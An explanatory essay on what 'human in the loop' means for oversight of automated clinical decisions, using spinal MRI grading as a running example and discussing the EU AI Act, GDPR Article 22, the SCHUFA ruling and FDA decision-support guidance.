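# What counts as a loop in human oversight of automated clinical decisions, and which loops humans should occupy

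## Where the word "loop" comes from, and the steps of a diagnosis

Human oversight of automated clinical decisions means giving a person, usually a clinician, some part in decisions that software makes or shapes. Hospitals use software to look for bleeding in the brain, warn of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and pick out patients who need extra help to stay out of hospital. This software can make mistakes, so lawmakers, regulators and professional bodies often ask for a "human in the loop", but they seldom say what the loop is or what the human should do there. The phrase began in engineering, where it had a fairly precise meaning, and it reached medicine after long use in aviation, weapons policy and machine learning.

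### Thermostats and supervisors

A control loop is a chain of causes that comes back to where it started. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the temperature someone has chosen, and switches the heater on if the room is too cold. The heater warms the room, which changes the next reading, and the thermostat switches the heater off once the room is warm enough. Engineers call this a closed loop because the effect of each action is measured and used to correct the next one. A boiler on a timer works in an open loop because it runs for a set time regardless of the temperature in the house.

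No human takes part in the thermostat's cycle. Someone chose the temperature and can change it, but the device measures and switches on its own. If a person replaces the thermostat and turns the heater on when they feel cold, that person closes the loop. In the oldest sense of the phrase, a human in the loop is a component doing a job that a sensor and a switch might also do. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, divides the field's history from 1940 to 1985 into three phases. In the second, engineers extended their models to the whole closed loop, including its human operator.

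Computers then took over direct control, leaving the operator to supervise. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) described this arrangement for the US National Research Council in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*. In supervisory control, strictly defined, one or more people set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes a control loop through its own sensors and motors. The name comes from the way a supervisor deals with staff, who turn general orders into detailed actions and report back in summary.

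An MIT laboratory was developing a system of this kind for undersea robots in the late 1970s. In one example program, the operator presses a button and a robot arm takes a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, turns it half a revolution and pulls. If the resistance is above a set level, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm goes back and turns again. If the resistance is lower, the nut is free and the program ends. The operator can take over at any time by pulling on the control stick.

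The system has two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, the arm turns, pulls and measures without needing a person. The operator is in the slower outer loop, where Sheridan and Hennessy list five activities: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors.

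### Cockpits, weapons and training data

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces today's use of "loop" to three sources, each with a different role for the human. In aviation, the human is there to prevent unintended harm. With autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions. In machine learning, the human supplies corrections that engineers can use to train the model further.

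Human-factors research from the 1990s complicates the aviation lineage. Researchers wrote about poor "out-of-the-loop" performance, meaning that people took over badly from an automated system when they had lost track of what it was doing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that this is a loop of information. It is close to the loop in "keep me in the loop", a request for news that usually implies no duty to act.

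In weapons policy, the term "human in the loop" emphasized permission. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition of human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force "only with a human command". The White House has also used the phrase in nuclear policy, barring executive agencies from using AI to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

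All of these meanings of "loop" carried over into medicine. A radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) who reviews a machine's reading may have to catch its errors, authorise the report and, by correcting it, produce training data for the next version. The radiologist could do one of these jobs well and another badly. Wilson and colleagues accept that training on human corrections is a real loop, since the model's output comes back as input, but they add that nobody designed learning loops to provide oversight. A correction that improves a later version of the model helps the current patient only if it also changes that patient's report.

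They also think "loop" is a poor metaphor for systems that make decisions. A robot takes in information from its sensors and sends instructions back to its motors, whereas a decision system draws information from many places and does not routinely send its decision back to them. This seems true of most of a diagnosis. A graded scan goes to the surgeon, and nothing in the process sends the result of treatment back to correct the grade. The word is still used in clinical settings, where a "loop" is in effect a stretch of decision-making in which a human does or does not take part, and people disagree about where it begins and ends.

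### In, on, out of, and in command

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), presented by the High-Level Expert Group on AI through the European Commission, contains a widely cited set of three models: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) discusses these and a fourth, human out of the loop. To illustrate all four, suppose that software grades a spinal scan and drafts the report.

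With a human in the loop, the process needs a human contribution to produce a result. For example, a report stays in a queue until a radiologist approves it. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself, but the human can stop or change it. Reports go out automatically while a radiologist watches them and can hold one back. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the report or can intervene before it takes effect. Methnani and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems that override the driver to avoid a collision when a human would react too slowly.

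*Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal site In Principle, describes being in command as high-level supervision that includes deciding when and how to use the system. A hospital committee that approves the software for adults only, and can later withdraw it, is in command. Its members may never look at a scan, and they can hold this authority whether a radiologist is in, on or out of the loop for each report.

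None of these positions guarantees useful oversight. Methnani and colleagues note that human input at every step can create bottlenecks, and the human may lack the information to influence each decision. A supervisor on the loop has to monitor the system and its surroundings, and will do harm if they trust the system too much or too little.

Writers also disagree on the terms. In *Humans in the Loop*, three American law professors, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), count anyone involved in an individual decision made with an algorithm as "in the loop". This includes people whom others would call "on the loop", and people who merely rubber-stamp the result. They chose this broad definition because the law often puts people into automated processes without making sure that they can do anything useful there. Military writers use additional terms. *Principles into Practice* describes a human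 "over" the loop, who has strategic oversight but little detailed control, and one "beside" it, who works in partnership with the machine.

### Seven steps from first visit to treatment

Lumbar spinal stenosis is a narrowing of the spaces in the lower spine through which the nerves pass. Most patients come to a doctor with lower back pain. The condition can be disabling but is not usually life-threatening. An MRI scan is essential to the assessment, because the choice of treatment depends partly on where the narrowing is and how severe it is. The person reading the scan has to inspect the central canal, the recesses at its sides and the openings through which nerves leave the spine. The work is repetitive and slow, and there are several grading systems and no agreed standard.

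A group that includes one of the researchers behind a Singapore model for reading these scans breaks the path from first visit to treatment into seven steps. In ordinary practice the work falls roughly as follows:

1. First visit: a clinician asks about the symptoms, examines the patient and orders a scan.
2. Scan: radiology staff operate the MRI machine.
3. Segmentation: a radiologist picks out the relevant structures on the images.
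4. Grading: the radiologist judges how severe the narrowing is at each place.
5. Diagnosis: the radiologist reports whether the scan shows stenosis.
6. Prognosis: the treating clinician or surgeon judges how the condition is likely to develop.
7. Treatment recommendation: the clinician or surgeon weighs the report against the symptoms and other tests, such as tests of nerve function, and advises the patient.

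The radiology department is responsible for steps two to five, and the treating clinician for the rest. The patient may experience the steps as one process, but often never meets the radiologist.

The Singapore model works on steps three and four, the reading of the scan. It draws boxes on the images to mark the regions it has graded. The radiologist reviews the boxes and changes any that look wrong, and then the software can generate the text of the report. When the model is used this way, the radiologist is in the loop even in the narrow sense, because there is no report until the review is complete.

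If the radiologist no longer reviews the scan but nothing else changes, the software grades the scan and the report goes straight to the surgeon, who still sees the patient, can look at the images and decides what to recommend. Some ethicists argue that this would be acceptable under certain conditions. The software does the same thing whether "the loop" means the reading of the scan or the whole path to treatment, but whether "the human" has been taken out of it depends on which one is meant.

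### What the human is there to do

Where the human stands and why anyone wants a human there are separate questions. Crootof and colleagues give an illustrative list of nine roles that policymakers might have in mind, and one person can fill several at once. In the table, the examples for the corrective, accountability and interface roles are based on theirs, and the other examples are hypothetical.

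| Role | What the human is there to do | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the accuracy of the result | A physician adjusts a risk estimate that assumes a blood transfusion, because the patient is a Jehovah's Witness |
| Resilience | Take over, or halt the system, when it fails | Radiologists grade scans by hand while the software is down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A surgeon explains why a scan does not warrant an operation |
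| Dignitary | Treat the patient as a person and not as a data point | A clinician hears the patient's own account before deciding about surgery |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A physician keeps the final say over advice from decision-support software, and answers for the outcome |
| Stand-in | Serve as a sign that someone has dealt with the risk | A hospital adds a sign-off box to every report to satisfy an inspector |
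| Friction | Slow the process down | The booking system offers no date for surgery until a surgeon confirms the referral |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A department keeps a reader for every scan in order to protect posts |
| Interface | Connect the software with the people who use it | A physician turns a patient's vague description of symptoms into medical terms for the software |

The corrective role is probably the one most people picture. It comes in three kinds: fixing plain mistakes, adapting a generally sound answer to unusual circumstances, and countering bias. It can matter a great deal. Crootof and colleagues describe a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud without human involvement, and a later audit put its error rate at 93 percent. Where a human had reviewed the accusations, the error rate was much lower but still 44 percent.

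Several of the other roles have nothing to do with accuracy. A surgeon's explanation may help a patient accept or contest a decision without making the decision more likely to be correct. A human in the friction role slows the system on purpose. The "warm body" role protects the worker's job, and Crootof and colleagues warn that saving doctors' jobs isn't worthwhile if the doctors' presence injures more patients. They also observe that professionals can easily present an interest in keeping their jobs as a concern about errors. The machine may still need checking, but this possible motive is a reason to ask for evidence that the checking works.

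The roles also require different powers. To correct errors, a person must be able to change the result. Crootof and colleagues argue that a person who justifies a decision needs insight into how the machine reached it but need not be able to change it. Somebody whose only function is to take the blame needs no power at all. A rule that a radiologist must sign every report is compatible with all three roles, so a hospital cannot determine from the rule alone how much time the radiologist needs per scan or whether the software must show its measurements.

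"Should a human be in the loop?" therefore combines two questions, which loop the human should be in and what purpose they should serve there. For example, a radiologist at step four can correct a measurement without meeting the patient, and a surgeon at step seven who measured nothing can still explain a recommendation and take responsibility for it.

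## How to decide where a loop begins and ends

A radiologist who corrects a grade and a surgeon who explains a recommendation can each be "the human in the loop", depending on where the loop starts and stops. Some writers draw the boundary around a single decision, and others around part of the patient's pathway. Under a more recent proposal, the test is whether the process could finish without the person, regardless of the person's position in it. Some critics want to drop the word "loop" altogether.

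### A single decision

Crootof and colleagues adopted a definition that includes many kinds of people, but they deliberately limited it to involvement in one particular decision. A human is in the loop if they can change that decision, approve it or immediately put it into effect. Their examples include a doctor who chooses whether to use a diagnostic tool on a patient, a lawyer who alters the settings of a document search halfway through, and a commander who declines to attack a target that an algorithm has recommended. They contrast these cases with a hiring system that scans CVs and video interviews and rejects applicants without anyone looking.

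They chose this definition because regulators tend to think this way, and then they argued against it. They object that it overlooks the engineers who select the training data, the managers who decide to use the software and the inspectors who study its failures, because a rule aimed at whoever handles the individual case applies to none of them. They also object that the definition doesn't specify what the decision is.

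Their example is an elevator. If the task is to move the car up or down when someone requests a floor, the machine does all of it, and the elevator operators who used to be in the loop are now out of it. If the task includes deciding when to call the elevator and which floor to visit, the passenger makes most of the decisions and the machine carries them out. The elevator is the same in both cases, so a lawmaker who wanted a human in the loop would have to define the loop before knowing whether anything needed to change.

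Software can grade a spinal scan from start to finish, just as an elevator can move between floors on its own. Deciding whether a patient should have surgery is more like choosing the floor, which is up to the passenger. If a rule requires a human in the loop of "the decision", a hospital can't tell which of these tasks the rule covers.

### A stretch of the patient's pathway

Hospitals can reduce that ambiguity by tracing the patient's path through care. The group that divided the spinal pathway into seven steps treats all seven as the full loop from the patient's point of view, with a smaller radiological loop inside it at steps two to five. When the radiologist stops reviewing scans, a human leaves the smaller loop, but the larger one still has a clinician at both ends. The group describes its proposal as removing some humans from one loop, and concedes that some people would not call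 this taking humans out of the loop, since a surgeon still makes the final decision.

Boundaries of this kind follow the divisions between departments, so a manager can see whose work changes and who is responsible for each part. But those divisions depend partly on how the work happens to be organised. Where surgeons read their own patients' scans, one person does steps three to seven, so there is no separate radiological loop for anyone to leave.

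The label is also imprecise. Someone still has to position the patient and run the MRI machine at step two, so the radiological loop includes a human even after the radiologist is removed. The loop has no human only if it is limited to the steps for interpreting the images.

### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) turn the usual distinction between "in" and "on" the loop into a causal test. A human is in the loop if no run of the process can produce an effective output without them, which Baum and Laux call constitutive involvement. A human is on the loop, with corrective involvement, if the process produces outputs when nobody outside it intervenes, but the human could prevent, modify or override an output or the process itself.

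To show why the difference between approval and veto matters, Baum and Laux use a scale of automation that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, the human has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. On the scale, this is one more increase in machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change in kind.

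On a busy afternoon, a hospital would notice the difference between requiring a radiologist to approve each report and giving the radiologist ten minutes to veto it. Reports the radiologist has no time to read would wait in the queue under the approval rule, but would reach the surgeon unchecked under the veto rule.

A radiologist who watches reports go out and chooses not to stop any of them is still on the loop. Watching makes no causal difference to those reports, though Baum and Laux think much of good oversight consists of it. When the radiologist stops a report, what happens to that report depends on them, but the others still go out without any action from them.

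Corrective involvement can come at three times. Synchronous involvement comes before an output takes effect, as when a radiologist holds back a doubtful report. A review that happens hours later is still synchronous if nobody has acted on the output yet, for example when a department releases the day's reports only after an evening review.

Asynchronous involvement comes after the system has acted, as when a weekly audit finds that the software exaggerates mild narrowing and the department has it adjusted. In anticipatory involvement, someone limits beforehand what the system may do, perhaps by barring it from reporting on patients with metal implants in the spine. This counts as involvement, and not as ordinary design, only if people can revise the limit after seeing how the system behaves.

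Only synchronous human involvement can change the decision about the current patient. A weekly audit helps only later patients. Two hospitals, one using each approach, could both say they have "a human on the loop" while offering an individual patient very different protection.

Baum and Laux acknowledge that their labels depend on what one takes the process to be. Their example is a self-driving car, where no single label covers all of driving. The car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand has anticipatory involvement.

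A strict reading of the definition of a gate also has odd results. The patient and the scanner operator are both necessary to any process that starts with the scan, so both count as being in the loop. But if any of five radiologists may sign a report, none of them is individually necessary, which leaves all five outside it. The definition works better if "human" means whoever holds a role and the process starts once the images exist, but these are further choices about where to draw the line.

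### Dropping the metaphor

Wilson and colleagues would see no point in such repairs. They object that decision systems have no return path, and they also think the metaphor does harm. They call this harm "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because people use the language of human involvement to show a system in its best light and leave out uncomfortable facts. A supplier can advertise a human in the loop without saying what this person sees, how much time they have, or how often they disagree with the machine.

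The law sometimes rewards this. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to mention a human role. Crootof and colleagues found a similar incentive in American medicine. Some software that supports a health professional's decisions can avoid review by the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of medical devices, if the professional can examine the basis for its recommendations. Duke University's team worked closely with regulators to make sure its sepsis warning system qualified. The exemption depends on whether the designer intends a professional to review the output, so it can cover software that would work well without one.

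The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has argued for reversing the metaphor, putting computers in the loop and humans at the centre. Wilson and colleagues object to this version too, because it still implies that there is a loop. They would describe each arrangement directly: who takes part and when, what information they have, when they can step in, and whether stepping in makes any difference.

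Some clinical care does work like a control loop, despite their flat statement that decision systems have nothing like one. A surgeon may recommend exercises and painkillers, see the patient again after six weeks, and reconsider if walking has become harder, so the result of one decision feeds into the next. The surgeon closes the loop, much like a person who turns on the heater when the room feels cold. An asynchronous audit can close another loop, around the software, if someone compares its grades with what surgeons later find.

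But follow-up corrects the treatment more readily than the grade. Patients get better or worse for many reasons, so nobody learns that the software graded a scan wrongly unless someone looks at the scan again. If the same software grades the follow-up scan, it may repeat the mistake. Patients whose scans it wrongly grades as normal may never come to the surgeon's clinic. So the objection still holds for the grade, unless a hospital deliberately sets up a return path.

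### One surgeon, several labels

Suppose a hospital drops the radiologist's review, so the software's report goes straight to the surgeon. The surgeon can send a doubtful report back for correction before acting on it, and the patient gets no recommendation until the surgeon decides on one.

| How one draws the boundary | What falls inside it | Where the surgeon stands |
|---|---|---|
| A single decision | The grade | In: the surgeon can have it changed |
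| A single decision | The treatment recommendation | In: the surgeon makes it |
| The patient's pathway | Steps two to five | Out: this loop closes when the software issues the report |
| The patient's pathway | Steps one to seven | In: the surgeon does the last step |
| A causal role | The process that produces the report | On: reports appear by default, but the surgeon can override one |
| A causal role | The process that produces the recommendation | In: there is no recommendation without the surgeon |
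| No loop | No boundary | No label: the surgeon sees the grade, images and patient before treatment, and can reject the grade |

The surgeon can be classed as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop for reading the scan, and much of the disagreement is about when a grade takes effect. The surgeon arrives too late to intervene if the grade takes effect when the software files the report, but in time if it takes effect when someone acts on it.

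The surgeon's powers also matter. A surgeon who could not send reports back would be out of the loop for the grade on the causal definition too, but still in the loop for the recommendation. Two people could agree on all the facts about this hospital and still disagree about whether it had kept a human in the loop.

### Whether a powerless human counts

A hospital could instead keep the radiologist but give them nothing useful to do. The radiologist might have to click "approve" on every report, with four seconds for each and no way to edit the grades. Crootof and colleagues count even a rubber-stamper as in the loop, although some of them, writing separately, had required human involvement to be meaningful.

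Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) take the stricter view in *Strange Loops*. They consider systems in which a machine does the initial sorting, and they count a human as in the loop only if that person has some meaningful influence over particular cases. Overriding the machine counts as influence, and so does moving a case up the queue. A clerk who brings urgent scans forward could therefore be in the loop while the radiologist who approves them is not. They leave out the people who design and train the software because they are studying what happens between the machine, the human and the person affected.

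Brennan-Marquez and colleagues then distinguish being in the loop from appearing to be in it. If the radiologist's name appears at the bottom of each report, patients will probably believe that a doctor has read their scans, even if none has. They call this mismatch "skeuomorphic humanity", after the design habit of making new things look like old ones. The reverse is "faux automation", as when a robot that seems to steer itself has a remote human driver.

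Either mismatch can confuse people about what they are dealing with and deprive them of a proper chance to contest a decision. It also makes it harder for the public to debate whether a task should be automatic, since people can't easily tell whether it already is.

Baum and Laux consider the clicking radiologist a gate, and therefore in the loop, because no report goes out without the click. But they reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to substantially reduce the risks it creates. On their account, an overseer stands on the loop, and they think Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for this role. One person can be both a gate and an overseer, though it is hard to judge a process from outside while also being part of it.

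A person can also have the power to intervene but lack an independent view. Baum and Laux suggest asking whether the human could in principle reach the same judgement without the machine. They describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its method of assessing risk has become the clinician's own, even when overriding it. Something similar might happen to a surgeon who has learned to look only where the software draws boxes.

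All of these writers would presumably agree that the four-second click protects nobody, but they disagree about whether it should still count as having a human in the loop. The looser definition is useful for finding bad rules because it includes every case where a law has assigned a person who lacks the means to do the job. The stricter definition seems better for writing new rules, since a hospital could not satisfy it with a token reviewer, but it is harder to apply. Anyone with a workflow diagram can check whether a report needs a signature, while somebody has to watch what the signer does to find out whether they have meaningful influence.

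### Where European law locates the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, makes the boundary a legal question. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a decision uses health data, such as a spinal scan, an exception applies only if the person has explicitly consented or the law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest. Suitable safeguards are required in both cases.

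If the decision is the surgeon's recommendation, Article 22 hardly affects a hospital that removes the radiologist, because a human still decides. If the decision is the software's grade, and the grade affects patients significantly enough, the hospital may have to ask each patient for explicit consent.

Before the main court ruling on this point, Crootof and colleagues warned that Article 22 seemed to cover only the last step of a process. They drew on *Is That Your Final Decision?* (Binns and Veale, 2021), which describes five complications that arise when a decision has several stages. Humans may review some people's cases but not others', for instance if radiologists read only the scans that the software grades as abnormal. It may be unclear where in the process the decision is made. It may also be unclear whether a step is significant because of what it could do to people or only because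 of what it did to a particular person.

The other two complications concern the early steps. First, an automated step can rule out some outcomes before a human is involved. If patients with a low grade never get a surgical appointment, even a conscientious surgeon is in the loop only for the patients they meet. Second, lawyers who concentrate on the final step may overlook the earlier ones. In a 2022 review for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, Mireille Hildebrandt called this second complication perhaps the most significant of the five, because earlier automated decisions shape the options open to the person who decides last.

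The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), soon had to determine where the decision was made in a process of this kind. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase the incorrect entries. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

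The Court considered three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automatic. They relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low to establish the effects. They concluded that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22.

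They also reasoned that drawing the boundary around the bank's decision alone would leave the borrower with a right to an explanation that nobody could give. SCHUFA would not have to disclose the logic behind the score, because scoring would count only as preparation. The bank might have to, but it generally would not know the logic.

By the same reasoning, a spinal grade might count as a decision if surgeons nearly always followed it, but probably not if they often departed from it after examining the patient. A commentator on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on a description of what lenders did with the scores. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has used a similar test. Its *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, which predates a 2025 reform of British data law, advises organisations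 to identify the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person.

A boundary that depends on behaviour can move. If surgeons question the grades at first but follow almost all of them a year later, the grade might become the decision even though nobody has changed the procedure. The comparison with credit is limited, however, because that gap arose from SCHUFA and the lenders being separate organisations, whereas a patient could question a single hospital about both its software and its surgeon.

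Adding a token reviewer does not take a process outside Article 22. European data protection authorities had already advised that a person who routinely applies a machine's results without actually influencing them does not count as human involvement. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) compares cases inside and outside Article 22. In 2021 a Portuguese university planned to use exam software that scored students' webcam footage for likely cheating, and it argued that professors would still decide whom to investigate. The national regulator rejected this argument because the professors had no guidance on how to interpret the scores and so might come to endorse them routinely.

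In the same year the Spanish regulator found that Caixabank's customer profiles fell outside Article 22, because the bank's employees used their own judgement when deciding on credit and prices. It still fined the bank €6 million, partly for failing to inform customers properly about the profiling. Mike concludes that a reviewer must have criteria for disagreeing with the machine, as well as the authority and a real opportunity to do so. A surgeon who examines the patient and can reject the grade seems to meet this standard more easily than a radiologist with four seconds per report.

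Mike also argues that courts should judge a series of small automated steps by their combined effect, so that an organisation cannot avoid the rule by splitting one decision into many. The law may change, because EU governments are revising their data protection rules and agreed a common position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

### Reasons for a boundary

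The CJEU could locate the decision at the score because it was trying to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing. A definition does not supply such a purpose. Baum and Laux's test gives an answer once someone has named the process, but it applies equally well to a grade, a report or a whole course of treatment, and it gives no reason to choose one over the others.

Where people draw a loop depends on which human choices they think matter, as the debate about weapons that may kill someone shows. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that rules on autonomous weapons focus on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets, and set aside others such as navigation. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build and use software that recommends targets, even though that software can also lead to deaths. The two sides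 could disagree about this even if they agreed on how every weapon works.

Anyone who wants a human in the loop that reads spinal scans has to explain what patients lose if no human assesses the scan until step seven. The most common answer is protection against the machine's mistakes.

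## The view that a clinician should review every result

On this view, a machine's result should not affect a patient's care until a clinician has checked it. Even if clinicians are no more accurate than the software, they can catch some errors that would otherwise reach the patient, as long as the two make different mistakes.

### Why a clinician should look

Clinicians often have information that the software doesn't. Suppose the spinal software, which uses only the images, reports severe narrowing low in the back. The radiologist may see from the referral letter that the patient has had an operation there, which could explain an odd shape on the scan. The surgeon may know that the patient walks for hours without pain.

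Software can also fail for reasons unrelated to the patient. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where it was developed but failed at other hospitals. It had learned to recognise features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Drabiak's *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (2022) lists more ordinary causes, such as a software upgrade, a change in terminology or a corrupted database.

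A weaker argument than the one from the patient's history is that a clinician who reads the results every day might notice when they stop making sense. An algorithm that has learned the wrong features can produce results that all look plausible, and Drabiak notes that such a fault may not become apparent until after prolonged use. Reviewing results one by one is a good way to find mistakes that are visible in a single patient, but someone has to compare results in bulk to find a fault that appears only as a pattern over hundreds of patients.

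Reviewing a result before the report goes out also lets a radiologist correct a wrong grade, which takes a minute or so, before it can lead to an unnecessary operation that nobody can undo.

Finally, medicine already relies on licensed professionals. Drabiak points out that state laws in the US specify who may diagnose a disease, perform surgery or give a medical opinion. Physicians also owe their patients loyalty, honesty, confidentiality and reasonable care, duties that software does not have. She concludes that software can inform a decision but physicians must have final control. A hospital that follows this advice needs no new institution, since it already employs people licensed to make such judgements.

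The argument from licensing shows only that a licensed person should give the medical opinion, and a surgeon who recommends an operation is licensed too. Someone could accept everything Drabiak says about final control and still let the software's grade go to the surgeon without a radiologist's review.

Drabiak also reports two worries about what happens when physicians leave the loop. They may lose the skills they need to recognise errors, and if every decision in a specialty follows the software's recommendations, they may lose the ability to discover better treatments. These are reasons for clinicians to keep making some diagnoses themselves. Approving the software's diagnoses might not maintain those skills.

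### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems. The current text, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
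- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

None of these is a duty to approve every result. The same article does contain such a duty for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers evidently knew how to require approval and did not require it for medicine. The loop in Article 14 is the running of the system, and on the face of it a hospital could comply by having a radiologist who monitors the reports and can hold one back. Article 26 also requires the hospital to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them,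 according to *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the Act.

Article 14 does not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force in July, set the date at 2 August 2028 for AI in such products, a year later than the previous deadline, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The European Commission can limit the requirements where medical device law protects patients equally well. A separate proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

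The American guidance has a different purpose. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA sets out the current terms of the exemption from review that Duke's team relied on for its sepsis warning system. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full text, the software must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. And it must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

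To meet the last condition, the FDA recommends that developers state which information the software uses, explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and describe the patients in their data. The software should also flag anything missing or unexpected in the current patient's record. The loop here is one recommendation about one patient, and the human must be able to understand the reasons for it and form their own judgement.

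The FDA thinks software for urgent decisions fails the test because a professional is unlikely to have enough time to review its reasoning. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticizes the FDA for still not saying when a decision counts as time-critical. But the guidance lists sepsis alarms as devices, so a warning system like Duke's would probably not qualify for the exemption today.

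The FDA treats a program that grades MRI scans of the spine as a device because it analyses a medical image, however carefully a radiologist reviews its work. But the guidance describes another program that uses the history and documented findings of a patient with chronic low back pain to recommend either conservative treatment or referral to a spinal surgeon. For this program, a clinician's review can in effect take the place of the FDA's, because the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules if a professional reviews the recommendation and the program meets the other conditions.

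*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes both the World Health Organization (WHO) and the American Medical Association (AMA). In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the WHO asks for assurance that "a clinician can override decisions made by AI systems", and that people can restrict and reverse what the system does on its own. The loop here is any decision an AI system makes, and the clinician needs the power to reject it.

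The AMA's 2024 policy covers the whole process of making a medical decision. It calls for specified points at which a qualified human can intervene and, "with few exceptions", a human in the loop who can override the model. The policy does not set where those points should be, so a surgeon at step seven might be enough, or a radiologist might also be needed at step four.

The provisions above require or encourage arrangements in which a person *can* reject a result, but none of them clearly requires a person to examine every one. A hospital that makes a radiologist sign each report goes further than these provisions do. They therefore require less than people sometimes suppose. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), for example, says that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.

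### A lump in the thyroid

Toro-Tobon and colleagues oppose relying on the clinician as a failsafe. Their opening example is an ordinary appointment in which an endocrinologist, a doctor who specialises in hormones and glands, examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound. The doctor finds a lump that looks like a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

If the endocrinologist accepts the tool's result, the patient may get unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. And if the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

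The endocrinologist should be well placed to review the result, as a specialist who has the patient in the room and has already formed an opinion, but the two possible mistakes would have very different consequences for the endocrinologist. A needless biopsy looks like caution, and probably nobody will ask about it, whereas after a missed cancer the record will show that the tool gave a warning and a named person dismissed it. An endocrinologist who is fairly sure that the lump is harmless therefore has a reason to order the biopsy anyway. If many do, the tool's false alarms will lead to needless biopsies despite the review.

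The endocrinologist also can't tell from the flag alone how worried to be. They need to know how often the tool is right *when it flags a lump that a specialist considers a cyst*. If it were right in one such case out of a thousand, leaving the lump alone would usually be sensible, but if it were right in three out of ten, a biopsy would be. They can't get this rate from the tool's overall accuracy, which also includes the lumps on which the tool and the specialist would have agreed.

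Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that the rule depends on the fragile assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can care for their patients and also reliably find errors in systems whose workings they can't see. The rule, they say, makes clinicians the "final guarantors" of the software's safety and shifts responsibility from developers to doctors. Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues raise a similar concern in a *Lancet* viewpoint. According to *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), a summary from the health information network HIFA, they think that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval.

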